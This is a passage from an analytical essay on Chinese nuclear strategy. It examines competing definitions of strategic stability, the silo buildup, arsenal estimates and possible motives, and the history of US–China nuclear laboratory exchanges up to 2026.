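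Zhao's later work holds that China's political leaders never accepted the Western definition, and their recent statements support this. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Tracking People's Daily's collection of translated Chinese commentary, *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, includes foreign minister Wang Yi's explanation of the phrase. He said it meant putting cooperation first, keeping competition within limits, managing differences and making peace last. He also said it required each country to respect the other's social system, path of development and core interests, but he did not mention warheads or missile defences.

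The two presidents used the phrase again at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Trump's agreement doesn't show that he shares Xi's understanding of it. An article in China-US Focus lists the lack of a shared definition first among three reasons Beijing had declined official talks on the subject. Li's school could have supplied a definition that most American specialists would accept, so the lack of one reflects the government's preferences more than any difficulty in translating the idea.

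Chinese commentary on the May summit gives some support to each of the three explanations. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that the American–Soviet framework could not simply be applied to China and the United States, partly because of the size of their nuclear forces and their strategic cultures. His colleague Wu Xinbo dismissed stability through mutual destruction as "negative" and argued that the new arrangement would win China time and space to develop. One would expect a rising but still weaker power to reason this way. Wang's demand for respect for each country's social system fits the regime insecurity explanation.

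This split is hard to reconcile with a single Chinese strategic culture. A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that the leaders' beliefs are what count, and that they side with the holistic school. But that is a claim about a few powerful people, and the leadership's beliefs could change when they leave office.

The split is discouraging for arms control because the Chinese experts closest to Western ideas may be the least powerful. American specialists also meet these experts most often, so they can easily overestimate how much the two governments agree. But Lu and Luo both work for the army, which plans the nuclear force. Military planners could be using the narrow idea to decide how many missiles China needs while Xi and Wang use the broad one in diplomacy. Zhao wrote in 2018 that mutual vulnerability was of the utmost importance to Chinese decision-makers. He may have been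 right both about that and about their rejection of the Western definition, because a leader can want a secure second strike without believing that it makes a relationship stable.

### Whether equal numbers matter

Chinese specialists seldom explain China's reluctance to accept limits by comparing warhead totals, though news reports often do, including AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). None of the writers in the CNA study argued that China should match the American total.

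Radzinsky reached a similar conclusion in his 2021 survey of Chinese military, Party and academic views. The main groups disagreed on other points, but none treated equal numbers as an important threshold. Military writers described the force they wanted as "small but streamlined" and cared more about its ability to survive an attack and get past defences. When they used the Chinese term for nuclear parity, *he junshi*, they mostly meant a balance of terror. Liu Chong, of a government-linked research institute, wrote that parity greatly reduces the chance of war between nuclear powers, but he meant parity in assured destruction. Without that context, an American reader might conclude that China was aiming for several thousand warheads.

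The writers in the CNA study do not say how many warheads China needs, but they do list what the number depends on. Their list amounts to the earlier formula for arriving warheads turned round, with an allowance for weapons that fail:

warheads needed = warheads that must arrive ÷ (share surviving × share getting past defences × share that work)

The figures below are invented to show how far the answer can move.

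| Warheads that must arrive | Share surviving | Share getting past defences | Share that work | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 250 |
| 50 | 20% | 25% | 80% | 1,250 |
| 100 | 20% | 25% | 80% | 2,500 |

American weapons and defences improve between the first row and the second. In the third, Chinese planners also decide that the United States would tolerate more damage than they had thought. The required number rises from well below China's present arsenal to four times its size, although the planners are never trying to match the United States. A larger American arsenal would matter only because it could destroy more Chinese weapons. *Science of Military Strategy* leaves the requirement even more open, because it calls for deterrence suited to each opponent and situation. Radzinsky concludes that China does not aspire to parity but is unlikely to stop at it.

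In 2020 the best-known dissenter, Hu Xijin, then editor of the Party newspaper *Global Times*, called for an arsenal of 1,000 warheads. He wanted it to "shape the attitudes of U.S. elites toward China", which is close to the motive that Zhao attributes to Xi. Newspaper editors don't decide the size of China's nuclear force, but the Pentagon now expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would make it harder for specialists to keep calling their country a medium power. Like the specialists, Hu does not treat equality as a goal. As Radzinsky points out, if 1,000 warheads failed to win American respect, the same reasoning would justify 1,500 or 2,000.

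This evidence poses a problem for the prediction that China will negotiate once it has as many warheads as the United States. If most of the specialists are right about their government, China may stop far short of the American total, and the prediction will never be tested. If American defences keep improving, or leaders think as Hu does, China could match that total and see no reason to stop. A forecast based on secure retaliation fits the writings much better, but it is hard to use because the shares in the calculation are guesses that each government keeps secret, and foreigners could not tell when Chinese leaders began to feel safe.

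### Who rejects mutual vulnerability?

Many Chinese specialists think that China accepts mutual vulnerability with the United States but that the United States refuses to accept it with China. This is the reverse of the usual Western complaint.

They can point to a good deal of evidence. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has since built defences for the whole country. In his essay for Brookings, Li says the United States has also become better at finding Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and is trying to track mobile missiles from space. For years American officials answered that their homeland defences were not directed at China. Then the Trump administration announced Golden Dome, a plan for a much larger missile defence system. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese arms control researcher, noted that the United States had never before publicly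 said its strategic defences were aimed at peer or near-peer rivals. Li says Chinese specialists see this as the United States publicly abandoning strategic stability.

Chinese specialists have a strong case against Golden Dome by the narrow Western definition of stability, because it is a means of damage limitation. The power-asymmetry explanation also predicts their complaint, since they justify the build-up by pointing to particular American weapons, and they complained more sharply when Washington announced a bigger missile defence. But this evidence is limited, as a leadership that wanted more warheads for prestige, or to protect its own rule, would also have good reason to blame Golden Dome.

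Some Americans think China will be able to retaliate whatever policy the United States adopts. Others think the United States must not accept being vulnerable to China and should use damage limitation to reduce the danger. Their main political argument is that if the United States accepted mutual vulnerability, Beijing would worry less about a nuclear war and might be more willing to attack Taiwan. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

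At least one Chinese scholar has reasoned as these Americans fear. Yang Yuan, who teaches international relations in Beijing, argued in 2021 that when both sides would suffer unbearably if a conflict got out of control, the one more willing to run that risk can make the other give way. He added that in regional disputes American interests are often "not really critical", so nuclear-armed states in the region tend to have more resolve. Kaufman and Waidelich call this alarming. They also find that Chinese writers worry a lot about other countries misreading China's weapons, but much less about China misjudging how strongly Americans feel about an issue.

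Yang's argument depends on what China's missiles can do, though. If 40 warheads would reach American cities after a first strike, they would do so whether or not a president had admitted it. Refusing to admit it might still deny Beijing a diplomatic victory. The stronger reason to reject vulnerability is that defences and counterforce weapons could reduce the 40 to a handful and so make an American promise to defend Taiwan more believable. But China can respond by building more missiles, and Li says that Chinese specialists consider it necessary to strengthen their deterrent for this reason.

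Li thinks the two countries could have asymmetric stability if Washington both acknowledged China's ability to retaliate and gave up trying to limit the damage from it. An acknowledgement alone would probably not satisfy him, since a president could make one and keep building Golden Dome. He reports one Chinese view that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but cannot stop their government from deploying weapons that undermine it. Much the same seems to be true of the Chinese participants.

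### How much the texts can prove

Even official phrases can be misread in translation. In 2022 Xi told the army to build "a strong system of strategic deterrence", which English-speaking readers could easily take to mean nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy* quotes a professor at a Chinese military university who explained the term soon afterwards. He said the American version of such a system includes conventional missiles, missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and information networks as well as nuclear forces. Western labels for Chinese strategy can also mislead. Cunningham and Fravel describe China's nuclear strategy as "assured retaliation", but the phrase appeared only once in the CNA texts, in a reference to their article.

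Kaufman and Waidelich's selection of texts probably makes Chinese opinion look more Western than it is. They were studying military deterrence and deliberately concentrated on the military side of strategic stability. Such a search will mostly find deterrence specialists, who are most likely to use the narrow definition. A contributor to a 2022 collection from the Pacific Forum, an American research institute, wrote that Chinese strategists generally define strategic stability so broadly that it covers almost all of foreign policy. Kaufman and Waidelich reply that most of their sources did not define it that broadly, and both accounts could be right about the people each side read or met.

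Censorship makes it hard to know why Chinese writers don't call for matching the largest arsenals. China's official position is that it doesn't seek to match them, so a scholar who privately wanted it to might not say so in print. But censors do allow some hawkish ideas. Hu Xijin published his call for 1,000 warheads, and Luo suggested in 2018 that giving up no first use could, in principle, help China in a crisis. Since writers could question the country's best-known nuclear pledge, the absence of any call for equal numbers is probably some evidence that they don't want them. Criticism of China's own conduct is much rarer. Some of the writers admit that abandoning no first use could lead to an arms race, but add that this would not be China's fault.

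Chinese specialists may also adjust what they say for foreign audiences. According to a report on an unofficial American–Chinese meeting in 2016, Chinese talk of "asymmetric strategic stability" seemed intended to reassure Americans that China was not seeking parity. The CNA study reduces this problem by using Chinese-language texts, though well-known Chinese scholars must expect Americans to translate their work.

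Published work is most useful when readers can compare it with what China later built. In 2018 Shao Haizhen and Qi Fei, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, compared the cost-effectiveness of different ways to launch nuclear weapons. They found that missiles on road vehicles best suited a country that would not use nuclear weapons first, because its weapons have to survive an attack before it can respond. Silos made more sense for a country that planned to strike first or launch on warning, since it could fire its missiles before an enemy destroyed them. By October 2021, according to Radzinsky, China had roughly 300 new silos.

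## What China built, and when

Building the silos was a departure from decades of restraint. In 2019, fifty-five years after its first test, China still had only about 290 warheads, and Zhang notes that most were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Both the restraint and its end need explaining, and an explanation that fits one often doesn't fit the other.

### Why the force stayed small

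China's leaders talked about a small nuclear force before they had any weapons. According to Zhang, Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, which suggests he did not have thousands in mind.

Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), asked why China went more than three decades without a force that could reliably survive a first strike. They attribute this partly to the beliefs of Mao, Deng and their successors, who thought that nuclear weapons were useful for little beyond deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats, and that a few weapons able to strike back would be enough. They also cite organisational obstacles. Political campaigns disrupted the armed forces, and the top leaders kept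 nuclear strategy to themselves, so hardly anyone in uniform had the expertise or standing to ask for more. Fravel and Medeiros point out that the leaders' beliefs continued to shape the force even when money and technical skill became available after the early 1980s.

A weak government that cared only about the balance of forces would be expected to build nuclear weapons as fast as it could afford to, but Li Bin judged in 2011 that China was choosing not to. Its stock of bomb material supports his view. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, but Kristensen and colleagues report that the remaining material was enough to double the arsenal in recent years and might be enough for about 1,000 warheads. In 2019, China may therefore have had the material for three times as many warheads as it had made. It also had the designs, because according to Zhang the current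 build-up uses warheads that Chinese scientists perfected before testing stopped in 1996.

A defender of the power-asymmetry explanation could answer that China was held back by the missiles it had available. Its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-31, appeared only in 2006 and could not reach the continental United States from its bases. More missiles in silos would have helped little if Li Bin was right that China needed 1,200 of them. This answer is reasonable for the years before 2006 but weak for the decade after, when China had a longer-range mobile missile and bought it in small numbers.

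Concern about cost also restrained China's nuclear build-up. The defence analyst Mark Cozad told The Cipher Brief that Beijing had long worried about what an arms race would do to an economy it was trying to modernise. In December 2016, a commentary on the Carnegie Endowment's website still argued that the arms race had ruined the Soviet economy, and that China's "lean and effective" force had deterred nuclear threats while the country grew rich. By then China had the world's second-largest economy, so the argument was about prudence rather than what the country could afford.

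Zhang offers a better version of the weakness explanation, in which only the balance with the main enemy counts. China's 1965 missile plan targeted both superpowers, with one type of missile for American bases in Asia and the Soviet Far East and another for the continental United States. After the 1969 border clashes, the Soviet Union became the main threat. In the 1980s, once China could retaliate against Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient and stopped building. China had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, but by then the two countries were nearly allies.

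This explains the 1980s very well, but it explains the two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 less well. The United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan in 1996 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and China responded to both with a slow modernisation. Zhang argues that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary only after 2011. If so, the explanation depends on how hostile Chinese leaders thought Washington was, as well as on what American weapons could do.

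Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, goes further and calls China's nuclear restraint a myth. Semafor quotes his view that China's approach was never "as philosophically unique as once thought". Some of Zhang's history supports him. In the 1970s, the Chinese military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, much as NATO planned to do. But a country with no special restraint is unlikely to have left that much plutonium unused for thirty years. The restraint seems to have been real, but it could have come from a few leaders' judgement of what was enough rather than a distinct Chinese philosophy.

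### From about 200 warheads to 620

For years, outsiders estimated that China had roughly 200 warheads. An old overview by the Federation of American Scientists reached that figure by halving earlier estimates. The table gives later estimates, with each Pentagon figure dated by the annual report it appeared in.

| Date | Estimated warheads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 290 | Zhang |
| 2020 | "low 200s" | Pentagon |
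| 2022 | more than 400 | Pentagon |
| 2023 | more than 500 | Pentagon |
| 2024 | more than 600 | Pentagon |
| March 2025 | about 600 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2025 | "low 600s" | Pentagon |
| July 2026 | about 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |

The Pentagon's estimates probably overstate how fast China's arsenal grew. Its 2020 figure was well below the 290 warheads that independent researchers had estimated for 2019, so part of the later rise to more than 400 may be American analysts counting warheads they had missed. Growth from 290 in 2019 to 620 at the start of 2026 averages about 50 warheads a year. The Pentagon says growth has recently slowed, and *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) had already put the total at about 600. China would have to add roughly 80 or 90 warheads a year to pass 1,000 by 2030.

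American forecasts of China's arsenal have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) quotes an American claim that China may reach parity within four or five years. If parity means equal total stockpiles, China would have to build more than 600 warheads a year, about twelve times its recent pace.

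China began building silo fields in its northern deserts in March 2020, and researchers outside China found all three in commercial satellite pictures in 2021. One of the researchers was Jeffrey Lewis, who in 2013 had expected only modest growth. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90, spaced about three kilometres apart. China is also digging 30 more silos for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuelled missile. The new silos outnumber all of Russia's, and Kristensen and colleagues call the construction the largest expansion ever of the Chinese arsenal.

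It is less certain how many of the silos hold missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100 do, but Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies. This doesn't refute the Pentagon's claim, because crews could have loaded missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead, but outsiders can't check the intelligence behind it.

Launching on warning requires sensors that can detect an incoming attack, missiles that can fire within minutes, and practised crews. China has been working on all three. By early 2025 it probably had five early-warning satellites, and its new silos are for solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. In a November 2021 exercise, umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and the commander ordered it to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. The report of the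 exercise did not specify whether the unit's missiles were nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues think China may only want the option of firing quickly once a crisis has begun, and they still believe that nearly all its warheads are in storage. In April 2026 the Chinese government told other Non-Proliferation Treaty members that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert" and raise it when the country is under nuclear threat.

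### What changed before the digging started

A belief that has lasted since Mao cannot by itself explain why China started building in the desert in 2020. Several changes in the preceding years could explain the timing. China had a new leader and, in its own view, a new main enemy. It was also much richer. Cozad suggested that its conventional forces had become good enough for Beijing to spend more on nuclear ones.

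Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. If that is right, the decision came before the trade war began in 2018, before the United States left the INF treaty in 2019, and nearly a decade before Golden Dome. In that case, those events cannot have started the programme, though they may have led Beijing to enlarge or accelerate it. Zhao thinks that worsening relations did accelerate it. Chinese complaints about Golden Dome may be sincere, but they do not explain silos that China dug years earlier.

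Growing wealth does not explain the timing of the buildup either, because China had been getting richer for decades. Goldstein, of Defense Priorities, wrote in 2022 that Beijing had deliberated for decades about enlarging the arsenal and acted partly because relations with Washington had declined steeply. The remaining explanations are Xi's leadership and the change of adversary, which are very hard to separate. Xi took power at the end of 2012, about a year after the date Zhang gives for that change, and Xi's expectations of American hostility were part of it.

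Culture can still play a part here, though a smaller one than its advocates usually claim. An old belief that falling behind invites attack may have little effect for decades, then shape how leaders respond once they see a threat. Semafor summarizes Zhao's latest argument in similar terms, saying that leaders built more weapons because they thought China's apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. But something other than culture triggered the buildup, and a country without China's history might have reacted the same way.

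### An entangled security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and arms in response, and both end up worse off although neither wanted to attack. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, argue that China and the United States are entering a security dilemma in which conventional and nuclear weapons are intertwined. They base this on Chinese-language writings about China's security environment and the future of its nuclear strategy.

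According to Fravel and colleagues, Chinese strategists worry more that Washington would use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, because the conventional balance in East Asia has shifted and the United States has developed nuclear weapons with lower explosive yields. The United States might be tempted to use them if it were about to lose a conventional war over Taiwan. The strategists also increasingly believe that American non-nuclear weapons could disable China's nuclear forces. China has responded by changing its posture to protect its second strike, partly with cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons that could blind American missile defences. Fravel and colleagues find only limited evidence that the underlying strategy has changed.

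If they are right, this is a problem for the power-asymmetry explanation, because China's nuclear worries grew as its conventional forces became stronger. Closing a gap in one kind of power can increase the demand for another, so there may be no general point at which a rising state starts to relax.

However, the account relies on the writings of strategists, which show what strategists fear, and the people who ordered the silos may have had other reasons. The dates are also a problem. The United States fitted its low-yield warhead to submarine missiles only around 2020, several years after Xi's reforms had, according to Zhang, set the scale of the force. Chinese planners could have anticipated the weapon before it was deployed, but are unlikely to have done so by 2015. The fear of conventional strikes on nuclear forces is older and fits the dates better.

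### Zhao's objections to the military explanation

Zhao does not deny that American weapons worried Chinese planners. He doubts that they were the main cause, and gives four reasons.

His strongest point is that China's buildup was out of proportion to the American programmes, which improved gradually and fairly openly, whereas China started three silo fields almost at once. China had not expanded its arsenal much after President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The 2002 comparison is much harder to dismiss than the 1983 one, which is unfair if Zhang is right that Beijing regarded Washington as a partner against Moscow at the time.

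One can also reply that a gradual threat may call for a sudden response, because silos protect a force by using up an attacker's warheads only if a country builds them in bulk. Ten extra silos would have given an American planner only ten more targets. Attacking all 320 new silos with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,770 that the United States has deployed. This would explain the scale of the construction, but not why China began in 2020 rather than in 2010.

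Zhao also argues that silos are a poor answer to missile defence, because decoys, manoeuvring warheads, or launches from directions that American radars cover badly would get more warheads through for less money. Russia had the same worry and developed exotic new missiles, though it was also under treaty limits and already had a large arsenal. Zhao seems to be right about missile defence. But he concedes that a large number of silos could help prevent a disarming first strike, and the silo fields are also out of range of the American conventional cruise missiles that Chinese specialists had been complaining about. China has also pursued the alternatives. In July 2021 it tested a glide vehicle that travelled some 40,000 kilometres around the world and came close to its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States from an unexpected direction.

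Silos would also suit a country that meant to strike first, as the two army researchers wrote in 2018, but few analysts think this is China's purpose. Kristensen and colleagues cite the American strategist Ashley Tellis, who argues that China would gain from a nuclear first strike in very few situations, even during a conventional war with the United States. His view weakens the case that the silos are meant for a first strike, but it doesn't help determine whether China built them for the political motive Zhao describes or simply to survive an attack.

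Zhao also says that Chinese nuclear experts neither expected the build-up nor understood it. Shortly before foreigners found the silos, senior specialists, including military ones, were still saying that the deterrent was largely credible. The 2016 commentary on Carnegie's website made the same claim. Yet experts had certainly heard the case for a build-up, because Zhao (2020) himself described an unprecedented public debate in China, in which supporters of a rapid expansion argued that "nothing else could work" to prevent a war with Washington. But that article appeared in August 2020, five months after crews had started work in the desert, so people were debating whether to begin an expansion that was already under way. Zhao is therefore probably right that most experts were not involved in the decision. This does not show that the decision had no military logic, because planners in the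 missile force may have had technical reasons that they did not share with professors.

The last objection, from Zhao, is that if American weapons had caused the expansion, the government would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. Instead, state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion and said that China was modernising its arsenal "for reliability and safety reasons". But there is a military reason to keep quiet, because an attacker who doesn't know which silos are full has to aim at all of them. Admitting a large expansion would also have been hard to reconcile with Beijing's claim, repeated in a November 2025 white paper, that its forces stay "at the minimum level required for national security".

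The denial is at least as hard to explain on Zhao's own account. If Xi wanted an arsenal that would impress Washington, it is odd that his government called the most impressive part of it a wind farm. China does show some of its weapons, which partly answers the objection. At a parade in September 2025, it drove a new intercontinental missile, the DF-61, through Beijing, along with a canister that apparently carried the silo version of another missile. Regime insecurity predicts that China would show off weapons without giving numbers, but a country using ambiguity to protect a small force could do the same.

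### The Party, the missile force and the experts

Most research on the build-up has concentrated on American weapons, so Leveringhaus looks for evidence in domestic politics. She finds that under Xi the Party has raised the social and political value of nuclear weapons to an unprecedented level. It celebrates "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme behind China's first atomic and hydrogen bombs and its first satellite, as an inspiration to citizens and to scientists working on projects such as high-speed rail. In December 2015 Xi turned the Second Artillery into the Rocket Force and gave it higher status. Its declared tasks, once limited to counterattack, now reportedly include "counter-balancing" and "winning wars". Leveringhaus cautions that "winning wars" may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, or may be meant to motivate the troops or intimidate the United States.

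A government could celebrate its nuclear past to strengthen its legitimacy but size its forces for purely military reasons, so the commemorations are only indirect evidence of why China built the silos. They do suggest that any future leader would find it harder to cut the arsenal, because the public has learned to associate it with national revival.

Like Zhao, Leveringhaus thinks that China's nuclear experts have lost influence under Xi, and she adds that there are fewer senior ones. The causes include retirements, the pandemic's halt to travel, and political changes such as the growing role of Party committees in universities. She fears that younger experts will be closer to the Party line and less well informed about strategy, though she warns against assuming that they will oppose arms control. Her statement that experts did not foresee the silos cites Zhao, so it should not count as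 independent evidence.

In July 2023 Xi removed the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar and replaced them with officers from the navy and the air force. China dismissed its defence minister that October. In early 2024 news reports described an American intelligence assessment that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably hiding repairs.

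The purges may explain why the force has been slow to reach full readiness, but they can't explain why China dug the silos three years earlier. To launch within minutes, a missile needs a warhead already mounted and officers whom the leadership trusts with it. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal times. Fear of disloyalty may therefore be holding alert levels down, even as Xi funds the satellites and silos that would allow higher ones.

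### What the forces reveal about motives

In *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, Logan and Saunders (2023) set out six possible motives, worked out what kind of force each would produce, and compared the results with China's actual and projected forces. They also considered other signs, such as how far China reacts to American policy, what its doctrine says and who makes the decisions. The middle column below follows from their descriptions of the motives, and the last column gives the 2026 evidence for comparison.

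| Motive | What one would expect to see | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Forces that can survive an attack, and growth that follows American weapons and defences | Mobile missiles, silos, early warning and longer-range submarine missiles; growth was more abrupt than the American changes |
| Nuclear shield, to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan | A secure second strike, plus an answer to limited nuclear use | About 300 launchers for the intermediate-range DF-26, up from 18 in 2018, but only about 100 warheads for regional missiles |
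| Great-power status | A force that resembles the American and Russian ones | Nuclear roles for missiles, submarines and bombers; new weapons on parade |
| Theatre deterrence | Nuclear weapons for the battlefield | The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads below 10 kilotons |
| Bureaucratic politics | A force shaped by bargains between services and weapons makers | Centralised decisions and a purged Rocket Force |
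| Superiority | More or better weapons than any rival | A stockpile one-sixth the size of the American one |

In 2023 Logan and Saunders found strong evidence for three explanations of China's nuclear buildup: a secure second strike, a nuclear shield and great-power status. They found weak support for bureaucratic politics and the least for theatre deterrence and superiority. Most of that still holds, but theatre deterrence now deserves more weight. They said that deploying low-yield weapons would mark a significant shift in Chinese thinking, and the Pentagon now expects such weapons. Kristensen and colleagues note that China could make one without new tests by disabling the second stage of an existing warhead, so foreigners might not notice.

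The three best-supported motives are hard to tell apart because each would lead China to build much the same weapons. A mobile missile with intercontinental range helps China survive an attack, discourages American intervention and looks impressive on parade. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, the observable changes do not clearly show what kind of arsenal China wants, or for what purpose. Kristensen and colleagues suspect a mixture of motives, including protection against a first strike, concern about missile defences and about Indian and Russian improvements, and prestige.

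Like culture, the desire for status has hardly changed, so it cannot fully explain China's buildup. Mao complained in 1964 that imperialist countries looked down on China for lacking atomic bombs. Deng said in 1988 that without its bombs and satellites China would not have counted as a major power, and Jiang wanted a force "commensurate with China's great power status". All three were content with a small arsenal. If Xi wants a large one for status, he must think a great power needs more warheads than his predecessors did, and the arsenals he has to compare with are the American and the Russian.

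Future growth in China's arsenal could show its motives more clearly than past growth does. If China mainly wants to survive an attack, it should slow down once enough of its missiles are safe, unless American defences keep expanding. If it wants status, it might keep building regardless. The recent slowdown is consistent with the first motive, but corruption, repairs and production problems could equally have caused it.

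Plutonium production may be a clearer sign. China's existing stock might support about 1,000 warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues think that going far beyond this would require new production. Zhang thinks the supply of material limits China less than many analysts assume, so the threshold could be higher. China is building two fast-breeder reactors in Fujian province that could produce weapons-grade plutonium. It says they are civilian, but it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. Expanding to 1,000 warheads would mostly use material that earlier leaders left behind, but making plutonium for weapons again would be a new decision to build a much bigger force than any of them had planned.

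## How China has behaved in nuclear diplomacy

Because the same missiles could serve several motives, this section examines what Chinese officials have accepted and refused in their dealings with Americans. The early record counts against the power-asymmetry explanation. In the 1980s and early 1990s, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, yet it let American weapons scientists visit its nuclear test site and its main warhead laboratory.

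### Americans at Lop Nur

The first visitor was Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Agnew accepted an invitation to China in the early 1980s on the condition that he could see Lop Nur, the desert test site. He walked through the tunnels, talked to the crews and, with his hosts' permission, took home rock samples. Los Alamos wanted the samples to help Americans estimate the size of Chinese tests, because the rock around an underground explosion affects the tremor that distant instruments record.

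A larger group followed in June 1990, led by John Hopkins, the head of the Los Alamos weapons programme. They visited the Lop Nur test site and several sites of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, including its institute in Mianyang. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that three of the five visitors were connected with American intelligence analysis. The trip had been planned for 1989, but the Tiananmen Square protests delayed it. China let American intelligence specialists onto its test site only a year after the Communist Party had feared for its survival, which fits poorly with both the regime insecurity and weakness explanations.

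The visits weaken the power-asymmetry explanation only to a limited extent, because seeing a test tunnel or a physics laboratory would not show an attacker where the missiles are. Hecker mentions no visits to missile bases. China also had more to learn than the Americans did. Agnew's hosts asked him for help with permissive action links, electronic codes that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation, but Washington refused to provide it. The hosts also kept some things secret. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, spent a week in October 1994 with the Mianyang scientists without knowing that their academy was carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur. That test helped China progress towards the more advanced warheads it would need to put several on one missile.

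A weak state could sensibly trade such access for knowledge and goodwill. The visits do rule out the cruder idea that weakness makes a government secretive about everything, and they make a deep cultural aversion to foreign visitors implausible.

The contacts also depended on who was allowed to issue invitations. Hecker found that the academy's director could approve foreign visits himself, as long as no foreign officials were involved. Yang Fujia, the Shanghai physicist who arranged many of the contacts, advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". If scientists have since lost influence under Xi, as Zhao and Leveringhaus think, that would help explain why China has become less open as it has grown stronger.

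### How the exchanges ended

In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured the three American weapons laboratories and asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for Hopkins's visit to Lop Nur, but the US Department of Energy refused. Li Bin writes in his Brookings essay that the United States had earlier indicated it would host the Chinese scientists and then reneged. Hecker reports the refusal but mentions no earlier commitment. Li thinks the episode did lasting harm, because Chinese organisers of later meetings kept worrying that Washington would block reciprocal visits again.

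The Chinese and American governments approved a programme of exchanges between their laboratories. Hecker had hoped for broad scientific co-operation, including work on making warheads safer, but American officials worried about espionage and limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Its topics included technologies for verifying agreements, which any future inspection system would need. In June 1998 the two sides held a week-long demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

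The programme collapsed after the Cox Report of 1999. Christopher Cox chaired a congressional committee that began by investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 it widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

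Hecker is hardly neutral, since he had promoted the exchanges and Lee had worked at his laboratory, though he does call Lee's security violations "egregious". Even if China was spying, its scientists had also given the Americans an unusual view of China's nuclear programme, so both sides were collecting information.

The report outraged Chinese scholars. Li says that scientists tried to revive the exchanges under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama but failed because the American side would not call the earlier ones "mutually beneficial". In 2001 the Bush administration also asked the organisers of a regular US–Chinese arms control conference to take strategic stability off the agenda. In 2018 Washington imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on a Chinese military department that had supplied experts for such meetings.

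Some Chinese distrust of transparency can therefore be explained by experience with Washington, without reference to ancient texts or Leninism. But that experience explains China's reluctance to exchange visits better than its secrecy about the size of its arsenal, which it maintained even when the exchanges were going well. China also signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, while it was still very weak.

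### "Happy to participate the next day"

In the summer of 2020, American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna to discuss what should replace New START, and the Americans complained that China had not come. In July, Fu Cong, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, replied that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to come down to China's level. He added that he knew this would not happen, according to an AP report carried by BusinessMirror.

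On paper, Fu's offer is the equal ceiling that the power-asymmetry explanation expects China to accept. The United States then had about 3,750 warheads in its military stockpile, and outside estimates for China ran from just over 200 to about 300. To accept, the United States would have had to give up more than nine-tenths of its warheads. Fu could make the offer safely because he was sure Washington would refuse.

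The offer also had a practical flaw, because the United States could not reduce its arsenal to China's level without knowing the size of China's arsenal, and Fu was defending ambiguity about that same figure that year. To carry out the offer, China would have had to publish a number and let somebody check it. No American government has tested whether Beijing would do that, so the episode is weak evidence for any explanation. It does show that Chinese diplomats are willing to talk about equal numbers, which most Chinese specialists say they do not want.

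Fu also claimed that Washington was using China as an excuse to escape all limits. He was wrong about the Biden administration, which extended New START for five years in 2021 without asking anything of China, but he has a better case against the second Trump administration.

### One meeting in November 2023

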